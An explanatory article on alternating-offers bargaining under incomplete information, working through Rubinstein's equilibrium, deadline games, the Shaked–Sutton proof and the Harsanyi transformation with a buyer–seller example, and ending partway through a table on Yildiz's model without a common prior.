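# Alternating-offers bargaining when the buyer does not know the seller's reservation price

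## Bargaining by alternating offers when both reservation prices are known

Alternating-offers bargaining is a model of negotiation from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two parties take turns proposing a deal until one of them accepts, and both lose something with each round of haggling. *Bargaining and markets* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990) dates the formal theory of bargaining to John Nash's work in the early 1950s. Before Nash, according to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), economists tended to attribute the outcome to a vague quality they called bargaining ability. Nash explained it by the parties' attitudes to risk, and in 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein explained it by their patience. Much of the later work on bargainers who do not know each other's limits starts from Rubinstein's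 solution.

A buyer and a seller are haggling over a single good. The good is worth 800 to the buyer, and both of them know it. The seller's lowest acceptable price is either 300 or 500, and only the seller knows which. An offer of 525 looks about right if that price is 300 but is too low to be accepted if it is 500. An offer of 635 would suit the seller in either case, but the buyer would pay about 110 more than necessary if the seller's lowest price is 300. The price they would reach without this uncertainty can be determined precisely, and it helps to know it before working out what the buyer should offer.

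A reservation price is the lowest price a seller would accept, or the highest a buyer would pay. The surplus is the buyer's reservation price minus the seller's. It is the total gain from trade, and the price determines how the two divide it. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of a house whose owner will not sell below £50,000 and a buyer who will pay up to £70,000. The surplus is £20,000, and any price in between leaves both better off, so both want to trade but disagree about the price. In the example here, the surplus is 500 if the seller's reservation price is 300, and 300 if it is 500.

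### The rules and the payoffs

Each stage of the game consists of one offer and the reply to it. In the first stage one party, say the seller, names a price. If the buyer accepts, they trade at that price and the game ends. If the buyer refuses, the buyer names a price in the second stage and the seller replies. They keep alternating until one accepts, with no limit on the number of stages. Neither party is bound by its earlier offers, and both get zero if they never agree.

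When they trade in the first stage, the seller gains the price minus the seller's reservation price, and the buyer gains 800 minus the price. With a reservation price of 300, a price of 550 gives each of them 250. Each stage of delay multiplies these gains by a discount factor, which is 0.8 for both parties, so trading at 550 is worth 200 to each of them in the second stage and 160 in the third. In general, an agreement at price p in stage n gives a seller with reservation price r a payoff of (p − r) × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹, and gives the buyer (800 − p) × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹.

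The loss of a fifth of the gain at every stage, which may seem large for ordinary haggling, can represent a risk of collapse in the talks instead of impatience. Binmore and colleagues describe a version in which nobody minds waiting, but each refusal carries some chance that the talks collapse for good. In one of Muthoo's examples, two firms are dividing the returns from a new technology when an outsider's better one makes it obsolete. If a collapse leaves both parties with nothing, and they care only about their average gain, a one-in-five chance of collapse after each refusal produces the same prices as a discount factor of 0.8.

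Without a cost of this sort, the seller could ask for 790 forever while the buyer offered 310 forever, and neither would have any reason to concede.

### From many equilibria to one

A strategy in this game specifies what a party will offer and accept after every possible course of the bargaining, including courses that the strategy itself would never lead to. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither party could do better by changing its own strategy while the other's stays the same.

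Ray's lecture notes *Binding Agreements I* (2006) show that any division of the surplus can result from a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the seller's reservation price is 300, and the seller always asks for 700 and refuses anything less, while the buyer always offers 700 and refuses to pay more. Given the seller's plan, the buyer cannot do better than pay 700 at once, and given the buyer's plan, the seller cannot get more than 700. These plans therefore form a Nash equilibrium, and the same construction works for a price of 350 or 790.

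The seller's threat to refuse 690 is a bluff. Accepting that offer would bring the seller 390 now, while refusing it and getting 700 in the next stage would bring 400 one stage late, which is worth only 320 now. The seller would therefore accept any offer above 620. Subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such bluffs by requiring the two strategies to be best replies to each other in every part of the game that can be played as a game by itself, whether or not play ever gets there.

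Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, proved that under this stricter test just one outcome survives. The party that opens proposes a particular division of the surplus, and the other accepts it immediately. If d₁ is the discount factor of the party making the offer and d₂ that of the party replying, the proposer's share of the surplus is

(1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂)

and the responder gets the rest. When both have the same discount factor d, this simplifies to 1/(1 + d) for the proposer and d/(1 + d) for the responder. The formula holds because the proposer offers exactly what makes the responder indifferent between accepting and waiting a stage to make the next offer.

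The theorem is more general than the formula. Rubinstein assumed that each party prefers more to less and sooner to later, that the effect of a delay depends on its length and not on when it begins, and that a party with more to gain needs more compensation for waiting. Discounting satisfies all these assumptions. Other plausible costs of delay satisfy only some of them and can give very different results. For example, each stage might cost each party a fixed sum instead of a proportion of its gain. By Rubinstein's result, if the seller opens and a stage costs the seller 5 and the buyer 10, the seller takes the entire surplus and the price is 800. If the two costs are swapped, a seller with a reservation price of 300 gets 305. If the costs are equal, there are many equilibria, and Binmore and colleagues note that when the common cost is small, some of these involve refused offers and delay,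 even though neither side has private information.

Uniqueness can also fail when the smallest price step is larger than the loss from one stage of delay. Binmore and colleagues give the example of two people dividing a dollar in whole cents with a discount factor above 0.99. A stage of delay then costs less than a cent, and any division can be an equilibrium. Rounding matters little with a discount factor of 0.8 and prices in the hundreds. With a third bargainer, uniqueness can fail at much lower discount factors. In an example by the economist Avner Shaked, which the same survey reproduces, three players take turns making proposals, and any division can be an equilibrium if their common discount factor is at least one half.

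Rubinstein's formula also requires that delay reduce the players' payoffs, which it does not do in some similar games. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026), which designs automated players for several economic games, applies the formula in a game where payoffs shrink each round. In its buyer–seller game, payoffs do not shrink, and the only pressure to agree comes from a limit on the number of rounds and the option to leave, so the automated player instead sets its price by a concession rule that depends on time.

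### The benchmark prices

With both discount factors at 0.8, the proposer gets 1/1.8 of the surplus, or about 55.6 percent, and the responder gets 44.4 percent. If the buyer's reservation price is 800 and the seller's is 300, the surplus is 500 and whoever opens gains 277.78. The price is therefore 577.78 if the seller opens and 522.22 if the buyer opens. If the seller's reservation price is 500 instead, the surplus is 300, and the price is 666.67 if the seller opens and 633.33 if the buyer opens.

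| Seller's reservation price | Surplus | Who opens | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 500 | Seller | 577.78 | 277.78 | 222.22 |
| 300 | 500 | Buyer | 522.22 | 222.22 | 277.78 |
| 500 | 300 | Seller | 666.67 | 166.67 | 133.33 |
| 500 | 300 | Buyer | 633.33 | 133.33 | 166.67 |

Cramton (1992), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, writes the same result in terms of prices. If B is the buyer's reservation price, S the seller's and d the common discount factor, a seller who makes the first offer proposes (B + dS)/(1 + d), and a buyer who makes the first offer proposes (S + dB)/(1 + d). With B = 800, S = 300 and d = 0.8, these offers are 1040/1.8 and 940/1.8, the first two prices in the table.

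All four prices assume that the buyer knows the seller's reservation price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a paper on AI agents bargaining in supply chains, uses the same formula to compute seller-first and buyer-first shares for each possible type of opponent. These shares do not by themselves predict the outcome when information is hidden, so the paper uses them as inputs to its analysis of that case.

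### Why patience and the first move pay

The party that makes the first offer has an advantage because refusing it delays agreement. Suppose the seller's reservation price is 300, the buyer's is 800, and the seller asks for 577.78. If the buyer accepts, the buyer gains 222.22. If the buyer refuses and offers 522.22 in the next stage, the seller will accept and the buyer will gain 277.78. But a gain one stage later is worth only 0.8 times as much, and 0.8 × 277.78 is 222.22, so the buyer does no better by refusing. The party that opens can therefore claim slightly more than half of the surplus, up to the point where the other side would rather wait.

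The advantage of making the first offer depends on how much the parties discount each stage. With a discount factor of 0.8 per stage, a seller whose reservation price is 300 gets 55.56 more by opening than by replying. If the parties can answer each other faster, so that the discount factor rises to 0.99, the seller opens at 551.26 and the buyer at 548.74, and it hardly matters who goes first. As the discount factor approaches 1, equally patient parties split the surplus evenly, at a price of 550.

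Patience strengthens a party's position in the same way. A party that loses little by waiting has a good alternative to any offer, so the other side must offer it more. If the seller's discount factor rises to 0.9 while the buyer's stays at 0.8, the seller opens at 657.14 instead of 577.78. With the two factors reversed, the seller opens at 478.57 and gets just over a third of the surplus despite moving first. If the responder places no value on delayed gains, the opener takes the whole surplus. Binmore and colleagues write that, in general, "it always pays to be more patient."

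The advantage of being more patient, unlike that of moving first, does not fade as the stages get shorter. Suppose the discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 apply per day, and the parties exchange offers many times a day. The price then settles near 640 whoever makes the first offer, still 90 above the even split. Muthoo concludes that it can be worth spending money to reduce one's own losses from delay. A union can build up a strike fund before wage talks, and a firm can build up stock. Muthoo's example is Margaret Thatcher, who had Britain's Coal Board stockpile a year's worth of coal before confronting the miners' union.

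An outside option can also raise a party's gain, but only if it is worth more than the party would get by bargaining. In the model of Binmore and colleagues, a party that refuses an offer can leave the talks for its best outside option. Suppose the seller's reservation price is 300 and the seller makes the first offer. Without outside options, the price is 577.78 and the buyer gains 222.22. If the buyer could leave for a deal worth 150 to it, the price stays at 577.78, because both sides know the buyer would not leave. If the outside deal is worth 250, the seller has to match it, and the price falls to 550.

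### What a seller gains by being misread

The buyer may face a low type, a seller whose reservation price is 300, or a high type, whose reservation price is 500. A low type that opens against a buyer who knows its reservation price sells at 577.78 and gains 277.78. If the buyer mistook it for the high type, it could open at 666.67 and gain 366.67, almost a third more. The low type would benefit even more from this mistake if the buyer opened, since the buyer would offer 633.33 instead of 522.22, raising the low type's gain by half.

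A low type would still benefit from posing as a high type if this delayed the sale by one stage, but not by two. Selling for 666.67 after one stage of delay is worth 0.8 × 366.67 = 293.33 to it, compared with 277.78 from selling at once for 577.78. After two stages of delay, the sale is worth only 234.67. The high type has no reason to pose as a low type, because it would then sell at 577.78 and its gain would drop from 166.67 to 77.78.

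Cramton observes that both sides understand this incentive, so a seller cannot simply announce a high reservation price and expect the buyer to believe it. The buyer in the example can do the same arithmetic as the seller, and knows that a high type would demand 666.67 and that a low type would like to get the same price by passing as a high type.

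## Solving the endless game by starting at the third stage

Game theorists usually solve a game with several stages by backward induction. They work out what the parties would do at the last stage, use that to solve the stage before it, and continue back to the first. Rubinstein's game has no last stage, because either party can always refuse another offer, so backward induction has no starting point.

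The third-stage method avoids this problem by treating the price at stage three as an unknown, working back to stage one, and then using the fact that the game looks the same from either stage. The method is easiest to follow after solving a game that has a last stage. In the calculations below, the seller makes the first offer, the buyer knows the seller's reservation price is 300, and both discount factors are 0.8, so the answer should be the benchmark price of 577.78.

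### Bargaining with a deadline

Binmore and colleagues credit Ingolf Ståhl with the first study of alternating offers. Ståhl's book *Bargaining Theory* (1972) covers questions such as how many of its own shares a company should offer for each share of a company it is buying. Ståhl solved games with a fixed number of stages by backward induction.

Suppose the talks end for good after two stages. If they reach stage two, the seller must take the buyer's offer or get nothing, so the buyer offers 300 and the seller accepts. The buyer then gains 500, which is worth only 400 at stage one because it comes a stage later. The buyer will therefore accept an opening price only if it leaves a gain of at least 400, so the seller opens at 400.

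If a third stage is added, the seller makes the final offer. The seller would ask 800 and gain 500, which is worth 400 at stage two. The buyer must therefore offer 700 at stage two, leaving the buyer a gain of 100, worth 80 at stage one. So the seller opens at 720, and the buyer accepts.

Both solutions assume that a party accepts an offer when accepting and refusing are worth the same to it. In the lecture slides *ECO2030*, Osborne (2018) also tries the opposite assumption and finds that the opening party then has no best offer. If the buyer refused 720 but accepted anything lower, the seller could always do better by asking for a price closer to 720, such as 719.50 instead of 719.

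Each additional stage changes the opening price by less than the one before:

| Number of stages | Who makes the last offer | Seller's opening price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seller | 800.00 |
| 2 | Buyer | 400.00 |
| 3 | Seller | 720.00 |
| 4 | Buyer | 464.00 |
| 5 | Seller | 668.80 |
| 6 | Buyer | 504.96 |
| 7 | Seller | 636.03 |

Making the last offer is a large advantage when the deadline is near, and a small one when it is far off. With 26 stages the seller opens at 576.94 and with 27 at 578.45. For an odd number of stages T, a course note titled *Finite Horizon Bilateral Bargaining (Stahl)* gives the share of the surplus that goes to the party that opens as

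1 − d + d² − … + dᵀ⁻¹

where d is the common discount factor. As T grows, this sum approaches 1/(1 + d), which is the opener's share in Rubinstein's game. The advantage fades only because delay is costly. If d is 1, as Rasmusen (1999), in *Bargaining*, points out, whoever makes the last offer takes the whole surplus, however many stages come before it.

One could therefore approximate the endless game by a game with a distant deadline, but the choice between them also depends on what the bargainers believe. *A Course in Game Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1994) calls a model without an end appropriate when the players believe after each stage that there will be another, even if the situation must end eventually. It recommends a model with a deadline when the players clearly see a final stage coming.

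Ståhl also considered games without a deadline, and made them solvable by assuming that the parties' attitudes to delay change over time. According to Binmore and colleagues, this produces a "critical period" in which one party would rather give in than continue, whatever might happen next. Backward induction can start from that period. In Rubinstein's game the cost of delay is the same at every stage, so it has no critical period.

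### Treating the third stage as a copy of the first

Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a simpler way to solve the endless game while studying a firm that bargains with its workers but can, with some difficulty, switch to unemployed outsiders (*Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, 1984). Rubinstein's own proof is harder to follow. Rasmusen (2001) attributes this to its generality, since it covers every cost of delay that meets Rubinstein's assumptions, while most later models use only a few simple ones.

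At stage three, as at stage one, the seller names a price, the buyer replies, and there is no limit on how many offers can follow. The two refused offers bind neither party. The only difference is that every gain is now worth 0.64 of what it was worth at the start. This factor applies equally to every possible outcome, so it does not affect any choice, and a price that is right for stage one is also right for stage three.

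Call the stage-three price P. The seller would gain P − 300 at stage three, so at stage two it accepts any offer that gives it at least 0.8 times as much. The buyer's best offer at stage two is therefore

300 + 0.8 × (P − 300) = 60 + 0.8P

That offer would leave the buyer a gain of 740 − 0.8P. Seen from stage one, this is worth 0.8 × (740 − 0.8P), or 592 − 0.64P. The seller has to leave the buyer that much, so it opens at

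800 − (592 − 0.64P) = 208 + 0.64P

Stage one is the same game as stage three, so the two prices should be equal:

P = 208 + 0.64P

The solution is P = 208/0.36 = 577.78, and the buyer's offer at stage two would be 60 + 0.8 × 577.78 = 522.22. With a reservation price of 500, the same steps give P = 240 + 0.64P, so the price is 666.67. In general, if the buyer's reservation price is B and the seller's is S, the equation is

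P = (1 − d)B + d(1 − d)S + d²P

and its solution is (B + dS)/(1 + d), the formula for a seller who makes the first offer.

Stage three is the most convenient starting point, but any later odd stage gives the same result. If the seller's price at stage five is an unknown P, it would be 208 + 0.64P at stage three and 341.12 + 0.4096P at stage one. Setting the stage-one price equal to P gives 577.78 again.

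### Why a wrong guess washes out

One can guess the stage-three price and work back to stage one instead of solving the equation. Suppose the guess is 800, the most the buyer would pay. The stage-one price is then 208 + 0.64 × 800 = 720. But if 720 is the price at stage one, it should also be the price at stage three, and using it there gives a new stage-one price of 668.80. Repeating the calculation gives 636.03 and then 615.06.

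A guess of 300, the least the seller would accept, gives 400, then 464, then 504.96. Both sequences approach 577.78, one from above and the other from below, because working back through two stages multiplies the error in the guess by 0.64. A guess 222.22 too high gives a price 142.22 too high, and after 13 rounds the error is below 1.

These prices also appear in the table of games with deadlines. The seller would ask 800 at stage three if that were the last stage. A stage-three price of 300 gives the seller no gain, just as if the talks had ended after stage two. Each further round of the calculation moves the deadline two stages later, so the deadline has less effect on the opening price.

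The discount factor determines how quickly the effect of the guess fades. At 0.99 per stage, each round removes only about 2 percent of the remaining error, so a deadline 27 stages away would still matter a great deal.

### What the equation leaves open

The equation assumes, without justification, that there is a single price for stage three. If the game had several equilibria, the parties might settle on 650 at stage three after one course of bargaining and on 450 after another. Working back from 650 gives 624 at stage one, and the two numbers would not have to match. Setting them equal finds the equilibria in which the seller's price is always the same, but does not show that there are no others.

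Textbook writers tend to be open about this. Battigalli (2023), in *Bargaining with Alternating Offers*, calls the derivation heuristic and then checks that the result is an equilibrium. Osborne introduces the constant prices as a "reasonable guess".

Shaked's three-player game shows how misleading the guess can be. If all three players have a discount factor of 0.8 and must use the same rule at every stage, *A Course in Game Theory* gives only one equilibrium, in which the first proposer gets 41 percent, the next player 33 percent and the last 26 percent. If the players can base their behaviour on what happened earlier, there are many other equilibria. In these, a player who is supposed to refuse an unwelcome proposal does so because the others will reward the refusal with the whole sum at the next stage.

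Even with two bargainers and repeating stages, there can be many equilibria. Busch and Wen (1995) find this in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, where the payoffs in each stage of disagreement depend on a separate game that the parties play during that stage. A union negotiating a wage, for example, might strike or keep working. How much each side loses by refusing an offer then depends on what it expects the other to do while they disagree.

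When delay has a fixed cost, the equation does not have a unique solution. If each stage costs both parties 5, then working back from a stage-three price of P, the buyer offers P − 5 at stage two, and the seller asks P at stage one. The equation becomes P = P, which every price satisfies, and that game does have many equilibria. If a stage costs the seller 5 and the buyer 10, the stage-one price is P + 5, and the equation has no solution. The price rises by 5 with every two stages of working back until it reaches Rubinstein's answer of 800.

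### The proof with highest and lowest payoffs

Shaked and Sutton's proof allows for many equilibria, with possibly different prices, and then shows that the seller's payoff is the same in the best and the worst of them.

Let M be the seller's highest gain in any subgame perfect equilibrium of a game that the seller opens, and m the lowest. Let N and n be the buyer's highest and lowest equilibrium gains in a game that the buyer opens. (Strictly, these are least upper and greatest lower bounds, since a highest or lowest gain might not exist.) Each is measured at the stage when its game opens. The values are the same whether that game begins at stage one or much later, because the remaining game has the same structure.

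Consider the seller's lowest gain. If the buyer refuses the opening price, the buyer makes the next offer and can gain at most N one stage late, or 0.8N. The buyer must therefore accept any price that leaves it more than that. So the seller can always secure almost 500 − 0.8N, and

m ≥ 500 − 0.8N

Now consider the buyer's highest gain when the buyer opens. The seller can always refuse and then open a game of its own, which is worth at least 0.8m. The two gains cannot add up to more than 500, so

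N ≤ 500 − 0.8m

This limit holds even if the equilibrium involves refused offers, because delay only reduces the total. Ray treats that case separately. An opener who deliberately makes an unacceptable offer can expect at most the discounted value of their highest gain, which is less than the gain itself.

Putting the two inequalities together gives

m ≥ 500 − 0.8 × (500 − 0.8m) = 100 + 0.64m

and therefore m ≥ 277.78. In the worst equilibrium for the seller, it still gains at least 277.78.

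The same argument bounds M, the seller's highest gain when it opens. Let n be the buyer's lowest gain when it opens. In that game the seller accepts any offer worth more than 0.8M to it, so n ≥ 500 − 0.8M. When the seller opens, the buyer can refuse and gain at least 0.8n, so M ≤ 500 − 0.8n. Combining these gives M ≤ 100 + 0.64M, so M ≤ 277.78. The seller's lowest gain is at least 277.78 and cannot exceed its highest, so both equal 277.78. By the same reasoning, the buyer gains 277.78 in any game it opens.

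The buyer can refuse the seller's opening price and get 277.78 one stage later. That is worth 222.22 at stage one, so the buyer must gain at least 222.22. This and the seller's 277.78 add up to 500, the entire surplus. Only an immediate sale yields that much, so the parties trade at stage one for 577.78.

It remains to show that an equilibrium exists. Suppose the seller always asks 577.78 and accepts 522.22 or more, and the buyer always offers 522.22 and accepts 577.78 or less. The buyer, as before, does no better by refusing 577.78. A seller who asks for more is refused and then sells for 522.22, for a discounted gain of 177.78 instead of 277.78. Similar checks show that the seller cannot gain by changing its replies, nor the buyer by changing its offers. Checking one departure at a time is enough because discounting makes gains in the distant future almost worthless. If a series of departures,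 even an endless one, raised a player's payoff, some finite part of it would too, and so would a single departure within that part.

### What has to be the same at both stages

The method works when the same party proposes at the first and third stages, the possible gains differ only by discounting, and the parties know the same things.

If the later stage has a different proposer from stage one, the equation can still have a solution, but a wrong one. A price of P at stage two leaves the buyer 800 − P, so the seller would open at 800 − 0.8 × (800 − P), or 160 + 0.8P. Setting this equal to P gives a price of 800, which the buyer, who proposes at stage two, would never offer. The right stage to use depends on the rules about who proposes. Ray considers bargaining in which chance picks the proposer at every stage. Stage two then matches stage one as well as stage three does, and with two parties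 and a discount factor of 0.8, the opener gets 60 percent of the surplus.

The gains may not match if the good loses value unevenly. Suppose nobody discounts, but the good is worth 50 less to the buyer at each stage, so its value falls from 800 to 750, then 700, and reaches 300 at stage eleven. Setting the prices at stages one and three equal would require P = P + 50, which is impossible. Ordinary backward induction still works because there is nothing to gain after stage ten, and it gives a price of 550 at stage one and 500 at stage three. Binmore and colleagues describe Ken Binmore's more general approach for gains that shrink in any pattern. It cuts the game off at later and later stages and keeps only the payoffs that remain possible however late the cut. If only one outcome remains, it is the limit of the outcomes with deadlines.

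When both reservation prices are public, a refusal reveals nothing about either side's payoffs, so the requirement that the parties know the same things is easy to overlook. What the parties expect of each other still matters. Binmore and colleagues object to assuming that bargainers behave alike at every stage. Under that assumption, a player who was supposed to propose an even split but has always demanded 60 percent is still expected to propose an even split next time. With two bargainers and known prices, the assumption is unnecessary because the proof derives the constant prices.

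If the buyer does not know the seller's reservation price, a refusal can be informative. A seller with a reservation price of 300 might accept 522.22 at stage two, while one with a reservation price of 500 would gain only 22.22 and might well hold out for more. If the seller refuses 522.22, the buyer therefore has reason to think that a reservation price of 500 is more likely than it was at the start. The buyer then knows more at stage three than at stage one, and the seller's best price may be different, so the two prices cannot simply be set equal.

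## The Harsanyi transformation

The buyer's best offer depends on how likely it thinks the seller's reservation price is to be 300. A buyer sure of 300 would open at 522.22, and one sure of 500 would open at 633.33. The seller's reply depends on what it thinks the buyer believes, because a low-type seller can hold out for a good price only if the buyer might mistake it for a high type. So the buyer has to guess what the seller thinks the buyer believes, the seller has to guess that guess, and so on without end.

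John Harsanyi (1967) called this an infinite regress in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*. He thought it was the main reason why game theorists had made so little progress on games in which players do not know each other's payoffs. Harsanyi also met the problem in the 1960s, when, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000), he advised the US government on disarmament talks with the Soviet Union in which neither side knew much about the other.

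The regress is awkward to write down. The buyer's first-order expectation is a probability distribution over the seller's possible reservation prices. The seller's second-order expectation is a distribution over the first-order expectations the buyer might hold, and the buyer's third-order expectation is a distribution over the seller's possible second-order expectations. Harsanyi accepted that mathematicians could make such objects rigorous, but thought the resulting models would be extremely cumbersome. He proposed analyzing a different game instead, in which a single probability distribution replaces the endless sequence of expectations.

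### Building the substitute game

In the running example, the construction takes five steps:

1. List the types. The seller has two, the low type (300) and the high type (500). The buyer has only one, because both parties know that the good is worth 800 to it.
2. Give each type a probability, q for the low type and 1 − q for the high type. Both parties know these numbers, which together form the common prior.
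3. Start the game with a chance move that draws the seller's type with those probabilities.
4. Show the result of the draw to the seller and not to the buyer.
5. Join the positions that the buyer cannot tell apart. Game theorists call such a group of positions an information set, and a player has to make the same choice throughout it.

The game tree then begins with two branches, one for each type. Suppose the seller makes the first offer and asks 600. The buyer sees the price but not the branch, so "600 from a low type" and "600 from a high type" form one information set, and the buyer must accept at both positions or refuse at both. Every other price the seller might ask has its own information set. If the buyer refuses and offers 550, the seller replies knowing its type. Accepting is worth 250 to the low type at that stage and 50 to the high type. If the seller refuses too and asks 580,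 the buyer again cannot distinguish two positions with the same history of offers but different seller types, and the tree continues without end.

If the buyer makes the first offer, its information set contains two nodes, one for each possible reservation price of the seller. The buyer would like to offer 522.22 at one and 633.33 at the other, but it has to name a single price because it cannot tell the nodes apart.

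The buyer's gain at any given price is the same on both branches. Trading at 600 in the first stage gives the buyer 200 and the seller either 300 or 100, depending on its type. The seller's type matters to the buyer only because the two types ask for different prices and accept different offers.

Harsanyi treated the new game as equivalent to the original situation if the players have the same strategies and payoffs in both and assign the same probabilities to whatever they do not know. He postulated that players would then behave the same way in both. A buyer who privately judges that the seller's reservation price is 300 with probability 0.6 should act like one who knows that a lottery had a 0.6 probability of setting it at 300.

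A type can include much more than a price. In Harsanyi's main example, two firms compete on price, and each firm's type covers its costs, its finances and how much it knows about its rival. Types can also represent uncertainty about an opponent's available moves. A player who is unsure whether an opponent has a certain move can assume that the move exists but has a ruinous payoff for some types of opponent.

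The seller's patience could therefore be the hidden feature instead of its reservation price. Suppose the buyer knows that the reservation price is 300 but not whether the seller's discount factor is 0.8 or 0.9. If the buyer knew the discount factor, the seller would open at 577.78 or 657.14 respectively, almost as far apart as the two types' opening offers in the running example. But the surplus is 500 either way, and both sellers gain from any price above 300. When the reservation price is hidden, the size of the surplus is uncertain, and the high type will refuse an offer of 400 however long the talks last. If a sale at 600 is delayed by one stage, the low type loses 60 and the high type loses 20, while a seller with a reservation price of 300 and a discount factor of 0.9 loses 30.

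### Incomplete and imperfect information

Poker players do not see each other's cards, but they all know the rules, the deck and what each hand is worth. Their information is imperfect but complete. Information is imperfect if a player may have to choose without knowing some earlier move (Bonanno, 2015). It is incomplete if some element of the game, such as a player's preferences, is not common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

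Bonanno's example is a person who threatens to sue you over a debt. A "tough" claimant will sue if you do not pay, while a "soft" one will drop the matter because a lawsuit is costly. You know every move available to both of you, but not which game you are in. The transformation treats the claimant's type as the result of an earlier chance move that you did not see, like the deal in poker. Bonanno remarks that, strictly speaking, there are situations of incomplete information but no games of incomplete information, and that the transformation turns these situations into games of complete but imperfect information.

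The transformed game no longer records the seller's actual type, so a strategy for the seller must cover both branches of the tree. Even if the seller knows that its reservation price is 300, its strategy must specify what it would ask if that price were 500. Bonanno suggests reading the high-type half of the strategy as the buyer's belief about what a high type would do. The low type needs to know this belief to choose its own price, because asking 650 will make the buyer think of a high type only if the buyer expects a high type to ask 650.

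### A lottery that never took place

The random draw of the seller's reservation price is fictional. Harsanyi conceded that his model seems to imply a moment, however short, when the seller exists but does not yet know its own price, and he called this assumption unrealistic.

Harsanyi offered two other ways to picture the game. In the first, the seller comes from a population in which a share q of sellers would take 300. This is nearly literal in a used-car market, but less so if the good is one of a kind. The second, which came from Reinhard Selten, treats each type as a separate player. The running example then has three players: the buyer, a seller with a reservation price of 300 and a seller with a reservation price of 500. All three choose their strategies, and a lottery then picks which seller takes part, while the other gets nothing. Each seller knows its own price from the start.

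The seller's best strategies are the same whether the seller chooses before or after the lottery determines the seller's type. Before the draw (the ex ante view), the seller would choose the plan with the highest average gain, weighting the low type's gain by q and the high type's by 1 − q. After the draw (the interim view), each type considers only its own gain. For any given strategy of the buyer, each type's actions affect only its own gain, so a plan that is best on average is also best for each type, provided that both types have positive probability.

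The ex ante and interim views differ if the seller can commit to a plan before learning its reservation price. If q is 0.5, a plan that raises the low type's gain by 60 and lowers the high type's by 40 raises the seller's expected gain by 10. A seller who did not yet know its price would therefore accept the plan, but one who already knew its price was 500 would not. Harsanyi warned that writing the game as a table of complete plans seems to introduce this kind of early commitment. The interim view is the right one for a seller who knows its price before bargaining begins.

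### Whether types can replace the endless guessing

The transformation can represent complex patterns of belief with only a few types. *Bayesian Games*, a set of lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, explains that a list of types with their probabilities generates the endless sequence of beliefs for each type. Here q alone determines every level of belief. If q is 0.6, the buyer gives 300 a probability of 0.6, both types of seller are certain that the buyer does, the buyer is certain that they are, and so on.

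In 1985 the mathematicians Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved a converse, that under some technical conditions every infinite sequence of beliefs whose levels do not contradict one another corresponds to a type in some large enough collection of types. Describing players by types therefore does not in itself rule out any coherent pattern of beliefs about beliefs.

Applied models, however, use a tiny part of that enormous collection. With two types of seller and one type of buyer, the seller knows exactly how probable the buyer thinks each reservation price is, something real sellers rarely know. A modeller can allow for this uncertainty by adding buyer types with different beliefs, but this makes the game more complicated.

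Another objection is that people do not reason through endless levels of beliefs. Kets (2014) notes in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information* that the standard framework treats players as having infinite depth of reasoning, and generalises Harsanyi's types to include players who stop at some finite level. Mertens and Zamir's theorem does not answer this objection, because it assumes that players' beliefs extend through every level.

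### The common prior

In the running example, assuming a common prior imposes no restriction. Only the buyer is uncertain, so the buyer's belief, whatever it is, can serve as the probability of the chance move. The assumption matters when the seller is uncertain too, even if only about what the buyer believes.

Suppose the seller does not know which of two possible buyers it faces. The hopeful buyer believes with probability 0.8 that the seller is the low type, with a reservation price of 300, and the wary buyer believes this with probability 0.2. If the low type thinks the buyer is hopeful with probability 0.8, and the high type thinks so with probability 0.2, a common prior exists. It assigns probability 0.4 to the low type meeting the hopeful buyer, 0.4 to the high type meeting the wary buyer, and 0.1 to each of the other two pairings. But if both types of seller consider the two buyers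 equally likely, no common prior exists, because any prior consistent with the sellers' beliefs would give both buyers the same belief about the seller. In one of Bonanno's exercises, with four possible states, a common prior exists only if one of the players holds a probability of exactly one fifth.

Without a common prior, there is no single set of odds for the chance move, so the usual form of the transformation fails. Selten's version, in which each type is a separate player, still works. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968), Harsanyi showed that the prior is essentially unique where one exists, and argued for assuming that one exists unless there are special reasons not to.

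Assuming a common prior means assuming that people's beliefs differ only because their information differs. The statistician Joseph Kadane and the public-policy scholar Patrick Larkey criticised Harsanyi's approach from the subjective view of probability, in which a probability is one person's degree of belief. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* tries to reconcile Harsanyi's approach with this view by having the players reveal their probabilities and payoffs through the gambles they accept.

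The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people with a common prior cannot openly disagree. If each knows the other's probability for some event, knows that the other knows, and so on, their probabilities must be equal. But negotiators often seem to disagree openly, with each side expecting the better deal. Many economists have blamed bargaining delays on this optimism.

In *Bargaining without a Common Prior* (2003), Muhamet Yildiz tested that explanation by dropping the common prior and keeping the rest of the theory. Both reservation prices are known in the model, but the parties disagree about who will get to make the offers, and each knows exactly what the other believes.

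Suppose the surplus is 500, the discount factor is 0.8, there are two stages, and each party is certain that it will make the second-stage offer. Whoever makes that offer takes all 500, because the other gets nothing by refusing. Each party therefore expects 400 from waiting, and no first-stage price can satisfy both, since they would need 800 between them. They wait for the second stage even though both know that the delay destroys a fifth of the surplus.

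Now suppose the game lasts five stages and each party is certain that it will make all the remaining offers. At the fifth stage, whoever makes the offer takes 500, as before. The table shows the results of working backward from that stage.

| Stage | What each party expects from waiting | Total needed for a deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400.00 | 800.00 | No deal |
| 3 | 320.00 | 640.00 | No deal |
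| 2 | 256.00 | 512.00 | No deal |
| 1 | 204.80 | 409.60 | Deal |

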